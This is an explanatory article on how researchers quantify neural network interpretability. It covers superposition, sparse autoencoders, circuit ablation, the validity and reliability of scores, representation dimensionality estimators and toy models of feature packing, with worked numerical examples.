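# Quantitative metrics for the interpretability of neural networks

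## What is measured when a neural network is called interpretable?

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. A common choice, ReLU, turns every negative sum into zero. A large network has billions of weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Anyone with access to the trained network can read every weight and still not know how it arrives at an answer. Interpretability research tries to find out, and its branch called mechanistic interpretability does so by studying the network's internal computations.

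Researchers report many numbers as measures of interpretability. Some describe a network, some describe the tools used to examine its internals, and some describe a single finding. A small hypothetical network illustrates the differences.

### A layer of three neurons

Suppose a network predicts the next word or punctuation mark of a text, and one of its layers has three neurons, A, B and C. The layer responds to five concepts, with these activations:

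| Concept in the text | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Computer code | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A question | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A number | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A place name | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

For each input, the layer produces three numbers. Together they form its activation vector, a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A whole dataset produces a cloud of these points, called the layer's representation. Each row of the table is a direction in this space, and a property of the input that the network represents as a direction is called a feature. A question in French gives (1, 0, 1), the sum of two rows. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that concepts correspond to directions and add up like this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings,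 since researchers have also found networks that represent some concepts nonlinearly.

Early work examined neurons one at a time, sometimes with success. In the mid-2010s, researchers who inspected text-processing networks by hand found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. No neuron in the table tracks a single feature that clearly. B activates for code, numbers and place names, so a reading of 0.6 on B alone does little to identify which of these is in the input. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic.

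The layer also has more features than dimensions, which is called superposition. Five directions cannot all be at right angles in three dimensions, so some overlap, and this makes some vectors ambiguous. The vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) could mean a number, or it could mean a text with some French in it, at strength 0.6, and some code, at strength 0.8. If French and code seldom occur together, this ambiguity seldom arises, which is why rare features can share dimensions with little confusion. This account goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied very small networks. It predicted that superposition would also occur in real networks but was much less certain that the detailed geometry would. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

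Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains. For example, two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are orthogonal, so two neurons can represent both without interference. Each neuron still responds to both features, because the directions are not aligned with the neuron axes. This misalignment is expected when nothing in the network's design singles out those axes. ReLU does single them out because it acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes a privileged basis.

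To undo the packing, researchers train a second, small network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a latent. In its standard form the training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|,

where h is the activation vector, ĥ its reconstruction, zᵢ the activation of latent i and λ a number that sets how heavily the training penalises active latents. For the ambiguous vector above, a single latent for numbers at strength 1 costs λ, while French at 0.6 plus code at 0.8 costs 1.4λ. Both rebuild the vector exactly, so the penalty favours the reading with one latent. Whether that reading is right depends on the text.

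A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour. For example, the proposed circuit for placing question marks correctly might be neuron C and its connection to the output. Researchers usually test such a claim by ablation, replacing C's activation with zero, its average or its value on some other text to see whether the question marks disappear. But zeroing C also changes the representation of a place name from (0, 0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.6, 0), which is indistinguishable to the rest of the network from a faint signal of code.

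### Three objects that share a word

One could now publish three interpretability scores for this layer. The first is the share of neurons that respond to a single concept, which is zero out of three. This is a property of the network, and it would change only if somebody retrained the network or revised the list of concepts. The second is the reconstruction error of the sparse autoencoder, which is a property of the tool. Training another autoencoder with a bigger dictionary would probably lower the error without changing the network. The third is the share of correct question marks that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the proposed circuit. This score applies to one explanation of one behaviour, and it could be high even if nothing else about the network is understood.

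The literature uses "interpretability" for all three. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a property that a network can have for a particular user and that designers can build in. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a different use, in which a person or a language model writes a description of what a unit responds to, a second reader uses it to predict when the unit becomes active, and the success rate counts as a measure of interpretability. Researchers then used this score, which rates the description, to judge how well their tools split networks into parts.

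A good score for one object does not carry over to another. Two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal processes, and Barez and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder is itself a second network, used as a stand-in for the one under study. It may contain features that the original lacks, or miss some that the original has. If a team searches the autoencoder for a circuit that produces deception and finds none, that does not guarantee that the original network has none.

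### Four kinds of evidence

Metrics also differ in their inputs. Geometric metrics use the shape of the activations, such as how many dimensions they occupy or how much feature directions overlap. In the table, overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0.8 for numbers and code and 0 for French and code. Structural metrics use the network's weights and connections, for instance by counting the non-zero weights in a layer or the neurons and connections in a circuit.

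A causal metric requires an intervention on the network. Suppose a network places 90 out of 100 question marks correctly, but only 18 after part C of the network is ablated. The ablation has removed 80 per cent of the performance, which is evidence that the behaviour depends on C. It does not establish that C is sufficient, which has to be tested by keeping C and ablating the rest.

Semantic metrics come closest to the everyday sense of understanding, because they measure whether a person or a language model can name what a unit responds to. They are also easy to get wrong. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) ran two simple sanity checks on commonly used metrics. Many gave the same score after massive changes to the concept labels, so they cannot distinguish a good description of a neuron from a bad one.

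Scores for attribution maps form a separate family. An attribution map marks the pixels or words of an input that mattered most for one output, but does not show how the network processed them. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed automatic metrics for attribution maps and other types of explanation. It found 362 publications that proposed such metrics and sorted the proposals into 41 groups, 25 of which apply to attribution maps. Few of the metrics come with a clear threshold for a good explanation. The review distinguishes the model, the explanation method and the method's output, much like the three objects above, because a person who sees a map highlight the wrong part of a picture cannot tell whether the method or the model failed.

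### Validity, reliability and invariance

These scores are proxy metrics, measurable quantities that stand in for understanding. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal, which cannot be measured directly from a layer of activations. Psychologists have long had the same difficulty with tests of personality and ability, and their vocabulary for it is useful here. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies that vocabulary to tests of how AI systems tend to behave.

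A metric is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Machine Psychometrics* gives the example of a sycophancy test that actually measures politeness. In interpretability, the standard worry about validity concerns sparsity. A sparse autoencoder looks easier to read when few latents are active per input, so developers reward sparsity. But if they enlarge the dictionary until every text in the dataset has its own latent, only one latent is active at a time and the reconstruction is perfect, yet the dictionary is only a copy of the data. Sharkey and colleagues use this limiting case to argue against making dictionaries ever larger and sparser, and they acknowledge that perhaps no proxy metric is sufficient.

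Faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the network does, has a validity problem of its own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two meanings of the term. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. A rule that adds a question mark to every sentence beginning with "who" or "why" might agree with the invented network on a whole test set, even though the network relies on word order. A score computed from outputs alone would then be perfect, but it would be wrong to take it as evidence about the mechanism. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) accordingly asks both what a score measures and which interpretation and decision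 it is supposed to support.

Reliability means that a repeated measurement gives a similar result. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tested this for automatic scores of feature descriptions by changing one part of the scoring at a time. It measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In one popular scoring method, simulation, a language model predicts a feature's activations from its description. When only the random draw changed, the correlation for simulation was negative, so the rankings of features agreed less than they would by chance. With a different body of text, it was 0.028 on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Another method, detection, reached 0.846 on the larger Apertus-8B when only the model writing the descriptions changed,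 but it also did poorly across random draws and bodies of text. Some of the sensitivity to text may reflect real differences, since a feature for French will look different in computer code. Causal metrics have a similar problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that the results of activation patching, which copies activations from one input into the processing of another, vary with how researchers corrupt the input and which metric they apply.

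A quantity is invariant under a change if the change leaves it as it was. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of the absolute value, which stays the same when a number changes sign. For interpretability metrics, the instructive change is a rotation. Rotating the space of the three-neuron layer by 45 degrees in the plane of A and B moves French from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71, 0) and code from (0, 1, 0) to about (−0.71, 0.71, 0). All angles between the five directions stay the same, so a metric built on overlaps keeps its value. A count of the concepts to which each neuron responds changes, because A now also responds to code and B to French. Researchers need a metric that changes under rotation to test whether features line up with neurons, but an invariant one to measure how many dimensions a layer uses. Comparing two architectures on one score also assumes what psychologists call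 measurement invariance, which means that a test works the same way in every group that takes it.

### Why no standard set exists

The field has no agreed set of metrics, which Sharkey and colleagues attribute to unresolved foundational problems. Nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature, so a score for how well a tool finds features can't be checked against a known correct answer. Plausible explanations are also hard to tell from faithful ones, because people can often find a convincing theme in the inputs that most strongly activate an arbitrary direction in activation space. Researchers also haven't settled on common test subjects comparable to the fruit fly in biology, which is inexpensive to keep and known in detail. The networks used so far meet only some of the requirements, such as open training data and several copies trained from different random starts. A partial solution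 is to compile a simple, known program into a network's weights, so that the correct explanation is known in advance, but such networks are small and artificial.

Almost two years later, Barez and colleagues still found incompatible metrics. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders by reconstruction and sparsity, and circuits by how much behaviour they recover, even when both are used to steer a model's output. Many studies also leave out null baselines, which are the scores a metric gives when there is nothing learned to find. The survey proposes five dimensions for all methods (attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability) as a starting point, with thresholds still to be calibrated. Existing benchmarks are narrower. SAEBench covers sparse autoencoders, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark covers circuits and the variables that researchers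 claim to have located inside a network.

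## How is the shape of a layer's representation measured?

Geometric metrics summarise the shape of a layer's activation vectors in a few numbers, most of which count dimensions. They take little compute and don't require a dictionary of features or a proposed circuit. There are several ways to count dimensions, and one count can rise while another falls on the same network.

### Linear dimensions

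Measures of shape usually start from the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron's activation varies over the dataset and how the neurons vary together. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions through the cloud of activations, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along one of them. If a layer of three neurons has the eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1, the matrix's rank, which is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, is 3. The rank would still be 3 if the two small eigenvalues were a million times smaller, so it is a poor guide to how many dimensions matter.

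The participation ratio is a softer count:

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² = 10² / (64 + 1 + 1) ≈ 1.52.

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes this ratio but raises the rank by one.

Effective rank uses entropy instead. Dividing each eigenvalue by the total gives the shares pᵢ, here 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the effective rank is

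exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) = exp(0.639) ≈ 1.89.

The effective rank exceeds the participation ratio because squaring gives more weight to the largest eigenvalue than entropy does. Some researchers compute the shares from the singular values of the data matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues once the mean has been subtracted. With singular values, the same layer has an effective rank of about 2.63. RankMe, a well-known score for image networks, uses singular values, so two papers can correctly report different effective ranks for the same layer.

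These numbers measure how many dimensions a layer uses, not how many features it represents, so a layer of three neurons can never score above 3, even if it represents five concepts. They also depend on the inputs. A language model will probably use fewer dimensions when run only on French recipes than when run on the whole web.

### Curved surfaces

*IDEST* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) uses a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, to distinguish effective dimension from intrinsic dimension. A point on the helix has three coordinates in the surrounding space, but a single number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate it, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. The participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension, is close to 3 if the helix has many turns and varies about equally along all three axes. Pulling the wire straight would lower the participation ratio to 1 and leave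 the intrinsic dimension unchanged.

A common way to estimate intrinsic dimension is TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017. For each point, the method divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. If the points lie at random on a d-dimensional surface with locally constant density, this ratio exceeds x with probability x⁻ᵈ. On a curve (d = 1), half of the ratios exceed 2. On a ten-dimensional surface, only about one in a thousand does, because volume grows so fast with distance that the second neighbour is hardly further away than the first. TwoNN picks the d that best fits the observed ratios.

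TwoNN assumes that points are placed randomly, and it can fail when they are not. If points sit at equal intervals along a helix, every point except the two at the ends has two nearest neighbours at the same distance. The ratio of those distances is then 1, which corresponds to an infinite dimension. Mordacq and colleagues tested this with up to 200 points, and the estimate diverged as the sample grew.

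### Spread within and between classes

If a network sorts its inputs into classes, researchers can also compare the spread within classes to the spread between them. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 that, late in training, the last hidden layer's activation vectors for each class shrink towards the class average. This is neural collapse, and the score NC1 measures how far it has gone. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, compute it as

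NC1 = (1/C) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where C is the number of classes, Σ_W the covariance within classes and Σ_B the covariance of the class averages. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, a form of matrix division that here leaves out directions in which the class averages hardly differ.

Suppose two classes have averages at −3 and 3 on one axis, with a variance of 1 inside each class along that axis. The variance between the averages is 9, so NC1 is (1/9)/2, or about 0.056. If the variance inside each class shrinks to 0.09, NC1 falls to 0.005. Spread at right angles to the axis doesn't affect the score.

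The metrics differ in what leaves them unchanged:

| Metric | Unchanged by | Changed by |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | any invertible linear map | the slightest noise in a new direction |
| Participation ratio, effective rank (mean subtracted) | rotation, shift, uniform scaling | rescaling a single neuron |
| True intrinsic dimension | all of these, and smooth bending | flattening the surface into fewer dimensions |
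| TwoNN estimate | rotation, shift, uniform scaling | noise, regular spacing of the points |
| NC1 | rotation, shift, uniform scaling | rescaling a single neuron, regrouping the classes |

Rotating the representation doesn't change any metric in the table, so none of them can test whether features line up with neurons. Sensitivity to rescaling is a bigger problem. If one multiplies a ReLU neuron's activation by ten and divides its outgoing weights by ten, the network computes the same function, but the participation ratio usually changes.

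### Bias in small samples

Small samples make the participation ratio come out too low. For example, if a layer has 1,000 neurons whose activations vary equally and independently, the true value is 1,000, but the estimate from 1,000 inputs is about 500.

The reason is clear from an equivalent formula, in which the participation ratio is the square of the vectors' average squared length, divided by the average squared inner product between the vectors of two inputs. If the vectors are scaled to a length of about 1, two different inputs have an average squared inner product of 1/1,000. But the standard calculation averages over all pairs, including each input paired with itself, which contributes 1. With 1,000 inputs, one pair in 1,000 is a self-pair, which adds another 1/1,000 to the denominator and halves the result. With 100 inputs the layer would score about 91, and with 10,000 about 909.

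For the general case, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

1/measured ≈ 1/n + 1/q + 1/true,

where n is the number of sampled inputs and q the number of sampled neurons. It holds when the values are large and neither the inputs nor the neurons differ much in overall activity. The term 1/q matters for brain recordings, which capture only some of the neurons in a region. It drops out for an artificial network in which researchers record the whole layer, as in the example above.

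The bias also shrinks the measured differences between networks. With 500 inputs, a layer with a true value of 200 would score about 143 and one with a true value of 1,000 about 333, so a fivefold difference would appear as a 2.3-fold difference. A layer with a true value of 20 would score less than one unit too low. A study that compares architectures on a small, fixed sample could therefore rank them correctly but miss much of the difference between them.

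To leave out the pairs that cause the bias, the new estimator averages only over combinations of different inputs and, if researchers also sampled the neurons, different neurons. It needs at least four inputs because subtracting the mean introduces terms that involve up to four. The numerator and denominator are then each unbiased. Their ratio still has a small bias, which Chun and colleagues consider negligible compared with the one they removed.

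They first tested the estimator on synthetic data with a true dimension of 50 and some added noise. With 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the uncorrected value should be about 29 according to the approximation above, but the corrected estimator recovered 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. The true dimension is unknown for recordings from mouse, macaque and human visual cortex, so they tested how much the estimates changed as they discarded inputs or neurons. The corrected estimate changed least, which is evidence that it is reliable, although a stable estimate could still be wrong.

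The last test used Llama 3, a language model, with 4,096 neurons per layer and 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the standard estimate of dimension was far too low, because 48 points cannot span more than 47 dimensions around their mean. It still followed the overall pattern across layers, rising towards the middle of the network and then falling. The corrected estimator revealed finer differences between layers that the bias had hidden.

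### A failed calibration

Intrinsic dimension also has sampling problems, and one can look for them by running an estimator on shapes of known dimension. Adly (2026) did this in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, a study of how much training data a network saves when its design respects a symmetry of the task. Before a planned measurement of the intrinsic dimension of the networks' representations, Adly calibrated three estimators, including TwoNN and the participation ratio. The calibration used spheres of dimension 1 to 8 in a 32-dimensional space, with 500 points each and noise of scale 0.05, to match the conditions of the planned measurement.

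TwoNN gave 18.7 for a true dimension of 1, and its estimates over the whole range were roughly 2 to 18 times too high. The participation ratio missed the curvature because it is a linear measure. The mean relative error exceeded the 50 per cent limit that Adly had set in advance, so Adly flagged all the intrinsic-dimension measurements as unreliable and drew no conclusions from them. The study was not registered externally, so only Adly's own statement shows that the limit was set first, but applying it counted against the study's own data.

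Adly blames the error on the small sample, the curvature and the many surrounding dimensions. A rough calculation suggests that noise alone could cause much of it. A sphere of dimension 1 is a circle, and with 500 points on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring points are on average about 0.013 apart. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 on each of the 32 axes, it moves a typical point by about 0.28, more than twenty times that spacing. The nearest neighbours of a point then depend mostly on the noise, which has 32 dimensions.

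Chun and colleagues saw the same weakness in a test with artificial curved data, where TwoNN considerably overestimated the dimension. They also adapted their corrected participation ratio to small neighbourhoods, which look nearly flat, and added a noise correction that compares two recordings of the same inputs. This version recovered the true dimension as the neighbourhoods shrank. It is slower than TwoNN because it requires the distances between all pairs of points.

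### Dimension and performance

Most researchers who publish such measurements want to know whether they predict a network's performance. Mordacq and colleagues proposed IdEst, an estimate of intrinsic dimension based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all points. In d dimensions, the tree's total length grows with the number of sampled points raised to the power (d − 1)/d, so it hardly grows on a curve and grows with the square root of the number of points on a surface. IdEst estimates d by computing the length for samples of increasing size. On the evenly spaced helix, it converged to the correct dimension, 1.

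They applied IdEst to 33 image networks, most of which had been trained on unlabelled images or on images paired with text. For each network they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's frozen activations, and used its accuracy as the measure of quality. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between IdEst and accuracy was −0.74, so networks with a lower intrinsic dimension tended to do better. The correlation for RankMe was 0.49, so networks with a higher effective rank tended to do better.

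The comparison is somewhat unfair to RankMe because its maximum is the width of the layer, so wider networks can score higher for that reason alone. Its developers had warned against using it across architectures. Results were mixed for choosing among training settings within one architecture. For VICReg, a training method that rewards spreading the variance over many dimensions, selecting by RankMe gave the best available network, at 69.1 per cent accuracy, and selecting by IdEst gave one at 65.5 per cent. For I-JEPA, which trains a network to predict hidden parts of an image, selecting by IdEst gave a network at 66.4 per cent, just below the best, and selecting by RankMe gave one at 61.9 per cent.

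When a network was trained with DINO, another method that needs no labels, its intrinsic dimension fell during training while its effective rank rose. Both can happen at once because a thin curve, like the helix, can wind through many linear dimensions. Mordacq and colleagues suggest that good networks compress their inputs onto a low-dimensional surface that curves through many linear dimensions, although they did not measure the curvature.

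Chou and colleagues tested whether geometry measured on familiar data can predict failure on new classes. They trained several families of image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each architecture, they varied the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the random seed and the optimiser. All networks exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on the training images and reached 88 to 95 per cent on test images. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on the classes of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, where accuracy varied much more.

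Effective dimension and utility consistently predicted this accuracy, and networks with lower values did worse on new classes. Both describe the cloud of points formed by the images of one class, with extra weight on the points that matter most for separating classes. Effective dimension measures how many dimensions the cloud has. Utility runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 0 when the classes collapse to points. The participation ratio of each class was also a strong predictor, while NC1 was weaker or less consistent.

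The next test used 20 published architectures, each with an older and a newer set of ImageNet weights. The newer weights always had the higher ImageNet accuracy. In RegNet X 1.6GF, for example, ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0 to 79.7 per cent with the newer weights, but effective dimension fell from 11.4 to 9.2, and accuracy at telling aircraft models apart fell from 40.4 to 23.0 per cent. The two markers pointed clearly to one set of weights for 14 architectures. Over nine new datasets, that set was the better one in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 per cent. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right only 37 per cent of the time.

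That gap makes the markers look better than they are. In 13 of the 14 cases they favoured the older weights, which were usually better on the new datasets. Based on the published results, always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons. The markers beat that rule by seven comparisons, all from one architecture, Wide ResNet. For the largest vision transformer, they were right on one dataset out of nine. The CIFAR-10 experiments are better evidence because the geometry varied within each architecture and optimiser.

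The pattern also has limits. On corrupted images of the familiar classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Untrained networks have a very high dimension but generalise poorly, so a higher dimension is a good sign only among networks that have already learned the task.

### A simple code or a collapsed one

These studies used accuracy as their outcome and did not test whether a person could explain a network, so any link to human understanding is an inference. The argument for a link is that if nearly all the variance in a layer lies along two directions, a researcher can plot the whole cloud of points and has only two directions to interpret.

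But a low count can also mean that the network has discarded information. Training without labels sometimes fails because the network produces nearly the same vector for every image, or vectors that occupy only a few dimensions. RankMe was designed to detect this failure, so its users treat a low effective rank as a warning sign. Neural collapse, in which each class shrinks to a point, is a milder case. The collapsed layer is simple to describe because it represents little besides the class label, but that description doesn't explain how the network arrived at the label.

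Chou and colleagues read low effective dimension and utility as a sign that a network relies on too few features. The standard example is a network that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when a cow stands on a beach. Chou and colleagues did not check which features their networks used, so this remains an interpretation. If it is right, a network that fails in this way might be easier to understand than one that uses more features, and discovering that it relies on grass would be a success for interpretability.

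Low intrinsic dimension can make a layer harder to interpret with the usual tools, most of which look for straight directions. If the activations lie on a circle, only the position around it varies, but these tools would find two directions, and neither alone determines that position.

To tell a simple code from a collapsed one, researchers have to check what information remains, for instance by training probes for distinctions the network should keep. They still have to find out what each direction represents. In a language model, the layer with eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1 would have a participation ratio of 1.52 whether its main direction tracked a text's language or its length.

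## How can superposition be measured?

A count of dimensions cannot exceed the number of neurons, so researchers need to know something about the features themselves to measure superposition. Most definitions come from small artificial networks, where researchers know the features exactly because they invented them. In a trained language model, they have to estimate the features first.

### The toy model

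The standard test case comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, weighted by the importance the experimenters assign to each feature.

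How the network represented five features in two dimensions depended on how rare the features were. When they were dense, it gave the two most important features a dimension each and did not represent the other three. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, the top four formed two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, all five formed a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the best network never represents more features than it has dimensions, however rare they are.

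Suppose a network has one dimension for two features. It can represent just the first feature, with W = (1, 0), or both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1), which is called an antipodal pair. With the antipodal pair, the input (0.7, 0) becomes h = 0.7. The readings along the two directions are 0.7 and −0.7, and ReLU sets the negative one to zero, so the output matches the input. Errors arise only when both features are active. For example, the input (0.7, 0.5) becomes h = 0.2, and the output is (0.2, 0).

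Suppose the features are equally important and each is active with probability p. Dropping one of them gives an average squared error of p/3 − p²/4 if the network outputs that feature's average instead. The antipodal pair gives an error of p²/3, because error occurs only when both features are active. At p = 0.1 the errors are 0.031 for dropping a feature and 0.003 for the pair, so sharing the dimension is far better. At p = 1 they are 0.083 and 0.333, so dropping a feature is better. The errors are equal at p = 4/7, where the best arrangement changes abruptly. *Toy Models of Superposition* found such jumps in trained networks too, with sharp boundaries between features that were dropped, shared a dimension or had their own.

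The number of features a layer holds also depends on the decoder used to read them out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions: the feature directions overlap, and a single decoder of a stated type recovers each feature to within a stated error. Its measure, the packing degree, is the number of features recovered per dimension. For the antipodal pair, the best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, while a ReLU decoder explains about 95 per cent at p = 0.1 and 99.5 per cent at p = 0.01. If the tolerance is 10 per cent of the variance, the same weights therefore have a packing degree of two with the ReLU decoder and zero with the linear one.

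### Feature dimensionality

The simplest measure for the toy model is the sum of the squared lengths of all feature vectors. A represented feature has a length of about 1 and a dropped one about 0, so the sum is roughly the number of features represented. Dividing the number of dimensions, m, by this sum gives the average number of dimensions per represented feature. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, this average stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity because the features had formed antipodal pairs.

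Feature dimensionality does the same for one feature at a time:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)².

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature i. The denominator projects every feature vector, including Wᵢ itself, onto the direction of feature i and adds up the squares, which gives roughly the number of features that share this direction. For vectors of length 1, the common arrangements work out as follows:

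| Arrangement | Sum of squared projections | Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal features | 1 | 1 |
| Antipodal pair | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Equilateral triangle in a plane | 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 | 2/3 |
| Regular pentagon in a plane | 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5 | 2/5 |

When features are packed efficiently, their dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions, as with the pentagon (5 × 2/5 = 2). In the three-neuron layer from the background section, the dimensionalities are 0.74 for French, 0.61 for questions, 0.50 for code, and 0.45 each for numbers and place names. They total 2.74, just under the three available dimensions, so this packing is slightly inefficient.

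In trained toy networks, the scores clustered at fractions like those in the table. Each fraction matched a regular shape, but these shapes may occur only in toy models.

A score of 1/2 doesn't show which features share a dimension, or why. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a three-dimensional layer in which the features for rock, paper and scissors form a triangle, and those for heads and tails form an antipodal pair orthogonal to it. Each feature scores 2/3 in the triangle and 1/2 in the pair, whatever the reason for the arrangement. The triangle might reflect a real relation among the three moves, whereas two unrelated concepts might share a dimension only because they seldom occur together. Ivanov and colleagues therefore also compute how each feature's squared length is divided among the eigenspaces of WWᵀ. These subspaces are mutually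 orthogonal, so features can interfere only within an eigenspace they share.

Squaring the overlaps in the denominator also removes their sign. Two features score 1/2 each whether their directions are opposite or identical, although ReLU can separate them only if they are opposite. If someone applies the formula to the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, two near-copies of one latent would therefore look like two features in superposition.

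### A missing normalisation

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a reproducible audit of sparse autoencoders, uses almost the same formula but leaves Wᵢ at its original length in the denominator:

‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

This equals the original score divided by ‖Wᵢ‖². The two versions agree for vectors of length 1 and for no others.

Bal's example has three features in two dimensions, with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶). The third has a squared length of 2 × 10⁻¹², so the network hardly represents it. In Bal's version, its squared overlaps with the other two are 10⁻¹² each, and its overlap with itself is negligible. The denominator is therefore also about 2 × 10⁻¹², so the score is 1.0, the same as for a feature with its own dimension. The original version uses the unit direction (0.71, 0.71), so the squared projections add up to 1 and the score is 2 ×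 10⁻¹².

With this change, a dropped feature gets a score of 1.0, the same as a dedicated one. Bal concludes that feature dimensionality cannot show whether a feature is represented and adds a separate check of ‖Wᵢ‖². The check is harmless, but only Bal's version needs it, since the original gives dropped features a score of 0. Bal's formula is not a misprint, because one of the audit's software tests requires the score of 1.0. Two other tests use orthonormal features and an antipodal pair, for which the two versions agree. Ivanov and colleagues write the original formula in an equivalent form, ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

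The error also affects Bal's results. Bal trained toy networks with up to 160 equally important features and 20 dimensions, and called a feature dedicated if it scored above 0.9. When no feature was ever zero, all 160 counted as dedicated, although 20 dimensions allow only 20 orthogonal directions. The original scores cannot sum to more than the number of dimensions, so at most 22 features could have exceeded 0.9.

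At the other extreme, with 99 per cent of the inputs set to zero, every feature scored about 0.08, although the average squared length was 1.40. Bal describes this as a third kind of geometry, which someone looking only at the score would mistake for 160 dropped features. Multiplying by 1.40 gives a score of about 0.11 under the original formula. That is above Bal's cut-off of 0.1 for features that might be missing and close to an equal share of the space (20/160 = 0.125), so these features would have counted as superposed from the start.

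Bal also found that measuring too early in training can overstate superposition. With 20 features in 20 dimensions, each feature can have its own dimension, but at 99 per cent sparsity about 82 per cent of the features looked superposed after 1,500 training steps. After 8,000 steps, none did. Rare features appear in few training examples, so the network takes longer to separate them.

### Partial and full representation

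In much larger toy networks, the number of features represented depends on the layer's width in a regular way. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, used 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active in an average input. They counted the represented features with a participation ratio of the squared lengths sᵢ² = ‖Wᵢ‖²:

r = (Σsᵢ²)² / Σsᵢ⁴.

For Bal's three vectors, r is 2, as it should be. Unlike the participation ratio of covariance eigenvalues, r can exceed the number of dimensions, m, because a layer can have more feature vectors than dimensions. Since r does not depend on the angles between the vectors, it indicates superposition only when it is larger than m.

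In narrow networks, some features had vectors of substantial length and the rest had vectors close to zero, even though all features were equally frequent and important. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation. As the width grew, more features had long vectors until all of them did, which they call full representation. Both phases involved superposition, because r was always larger than m.

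The transition depends on the cost of dropping a feature compared with the cost of representing it. Dropping a feature costs an error that doesn't depend on the width. Representing it adds interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the layer gets wider. If Ē is the average number of active features, the two costs balance at a width of order

Ē ln(n/Ē).

For the networks above, this is 50 × ln 200, or about 265, times a constant that depends on how much the activation strengths vary. Below the transition, the error depends only weakly on the width. Well above it, doubling the width roughly halves the error, while doubling the number of active features nearly quadruples the error. When some features are more frequent than others, the network represents the frequent ones first and gives them more space, and it needs a wider layer to represent them all.

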